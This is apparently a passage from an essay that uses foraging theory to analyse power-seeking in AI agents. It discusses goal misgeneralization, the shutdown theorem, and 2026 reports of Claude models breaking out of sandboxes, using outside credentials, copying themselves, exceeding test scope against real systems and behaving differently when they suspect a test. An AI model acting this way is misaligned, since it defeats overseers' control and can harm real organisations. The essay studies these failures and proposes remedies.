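Animals may carry habits into settings where the habits no longer help, as laboratory pigeons that overstay perhaps do. Ngo and colleagues describe a closer parallel in an artificial agent, from an experiment published in 2022 by Lauro Langosco and others. The agent earned reward for opening boxes, and each box used up one key. During training there were more boxes than keys. When the researchers tested the agent with more keys than boxes, it kept collecting keys competently, although most were now useless.

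Collecting keys had become something like an end in itself for the agent. Every key was useful in training, so a policy of collecting all keys earned the same reward as one of collecting only those needed. The result resembles hoarding after a life of scarcity, but keys only open boxes, so it is evidence that agents can keep gathering a resource after it stops being useful, not that they come to seek general power.

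Foraging theory also gives reasons to expect less carry-over. Animals often adjust how much they store to current conditions, such as how reliable food is and how common predators seem. An agent can also learn a conditional rule if its training includes both shortage and surplus. An obvious remedy for the key collector would be to include some training worlds with more keys than it needs.

That remedy is limited because a trainer cannot create a surplus of every resource an agent might later meet. Ngo and colleagues add that greater competence may not help. They distinguish an agent that acts incompetently in a new setting from one that competently pursues the wrong goal. A better model of the world would correct the first agent's mistakes, but it might only help the second, such as a key collector, find useless keys faster. Carry-over is therefore possible and has been cleanly demonstrated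 at least once. What carries over depends on the training, and an agent may just as well keep a habit of stopping when it has enough.

### Taking what others need

Foraging theory predicts conflict only where needs overlap and supply is limited, as when Leibo's agents competed for scarce apples. Two birds that eat different insects can share a tree. Similarly, an agent that saves a thousand spare text files takes nothing that others need.

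POWER measures what one agent could achieve from a state. Its definition does not include what anyone else loses, so moving to the hub counts as seeking power even if no one else is in the building.

Still, people own and use many of the resources that help most with computer-based tasks, including money and machines. Access differs slightly, because an agent can copy a password without taking it from its owner. The conflict there is over control, because people need to be able to withdraw an agent's access or switch it off, and an agent that preserves its options would have a reason to prevent that. The shutdown theorem is most relevant here, since it concerns losing every option at once.

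However, an agent with a reason to take something may still not take it. Thorstad notes that many of the theorems describe agents with no substantial moral understanding or motivation, although existing systems can already reproduce a wide range of human moral judgements. He also finds it odd to assume that an agent is clever enough to overpower humanity yet simple enough for basic reinforcement learning to describe. Researchers use reinforcement learning to model much of animal cognition but only part of human cognition. By the same reasoning, a foraging model may describe a great tit better than it describes the kind of system people fear.

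The strongest answer is that a model can understand a rule without following it. It can explain why theft is wrong and still have habits learned from rewards that took no account of theft. Penalties may not remove these habits. Ngo and colleagues warn that penalising the misbehaviour supervisors notice also rewards misbehaviour too subtle for them to notice. Developers have begun to test whether capable models respect other people's resources.

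### Models outside their sandboxes

In 2025 Yufei He and colleagues compared language models trained directly by reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained on human feedback. They expected the first group to pursue instrumental goals more readily. In one early case, a model given the task of making money started copying itself. Such cases show that models can produce this behaviour, but they are weak evidence about its cause. The two groups differ in much more than their training method, and a model may copy itself because AIs in stories often do.

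More recent evidence comes from Anthropic, which tests whether its Claude models stay inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that in deliberately weakened sandboxes, Anthropic's newest model, Mythos 5.2, used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the older Mythos 5.

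*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) is Anthropic's own account of tests that give a model routine tasks and place something outside the sandbox that would help it finish. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to misaligned behaviour far less often than earlier models. The 3.1% figure probably measures that further step, since it is much lower than a fifth. If so, the newer models have improved in what they do after reaching outside the sandbox, but they still often reach outside it.

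The low test rate of 3.1% may also not carry over fully to ordinary use. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites a separate set of audits of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, internal signs suggested that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, so it is unclear whether the 3.1% rate is too low, or by how much.

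The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real systems, people and organisations.

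### Seeking resources, or failing to stop

An agent that picks up a working credential has probably sought power by Turner's definition, because it can now reach more states than before. But the definition is relative, so opening an unlocked cupboard would count too. The power-seeking that worries people means gaining more than the present task needs. In Siren, what the agent takes from outside the sandbox helps with the task, so taking it does not show that the agent would seek more than the task needs.

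Over-persistence explains more of the evidence. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of finishing a task by permitted means and a 60% chance if it goes outside them. A pass-or-fail reward that ignores the method favours going outside them and gives nothing to an agent that stops and reports the obstacle. An agent about to miss a threshold has a similar reason to gamble. In its report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes unsanctioned acts in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. Anthropic judged that these acts served the user's task and not an independent goal.

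Foraging theory suggests part of a remedy. A forager stays in a poor patch if it has nowhere better to go, and an agent with a pass-or-fail reward likewise gains nothing by stopping. If the trainer gave a reward of 1 for success and 0.1 for an honest report of failure, an agent limited to permitted means should stop once its chance of success fell below 10%. This is the patch-leaving rule, with the report in place of a fresh patch. The reward for reporting would not be enough if a route outside the permitted means offered a 60% chance of success, so the trainer would also have to make that route worth less than the report.

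Other cases fit neither description well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. A model that believed the testers did not know the systems were real, so its actions are weak evidence of what it would knowingly take from people. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe.

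Confusion about permission may also explain part of the Siren results. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures could reduce reaching outside the sandbox by up to 96%. Their recommendations include describing the sandbox and its rules to the model and giving it a way to report weaknesses. If a model were strongly driven to gain access, explaining the rules should not change its behavior so easily, although a model that expected someone to check might also behave better once the rules were explicit.

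A test could separate these readings by placing two things outside the sandbox: a file that would complete the current task, and a credential that is useless for it but valuable for many others. An over-persistent agent should take the file, mostly when it is stuck, and ignore the credential. A confused agent should leave both alone once it knows the systems are real and off limits. Taking the credential anyway, and keeping it after finishing the task, would be much better evidence of power-seeking than any of the acts described here.
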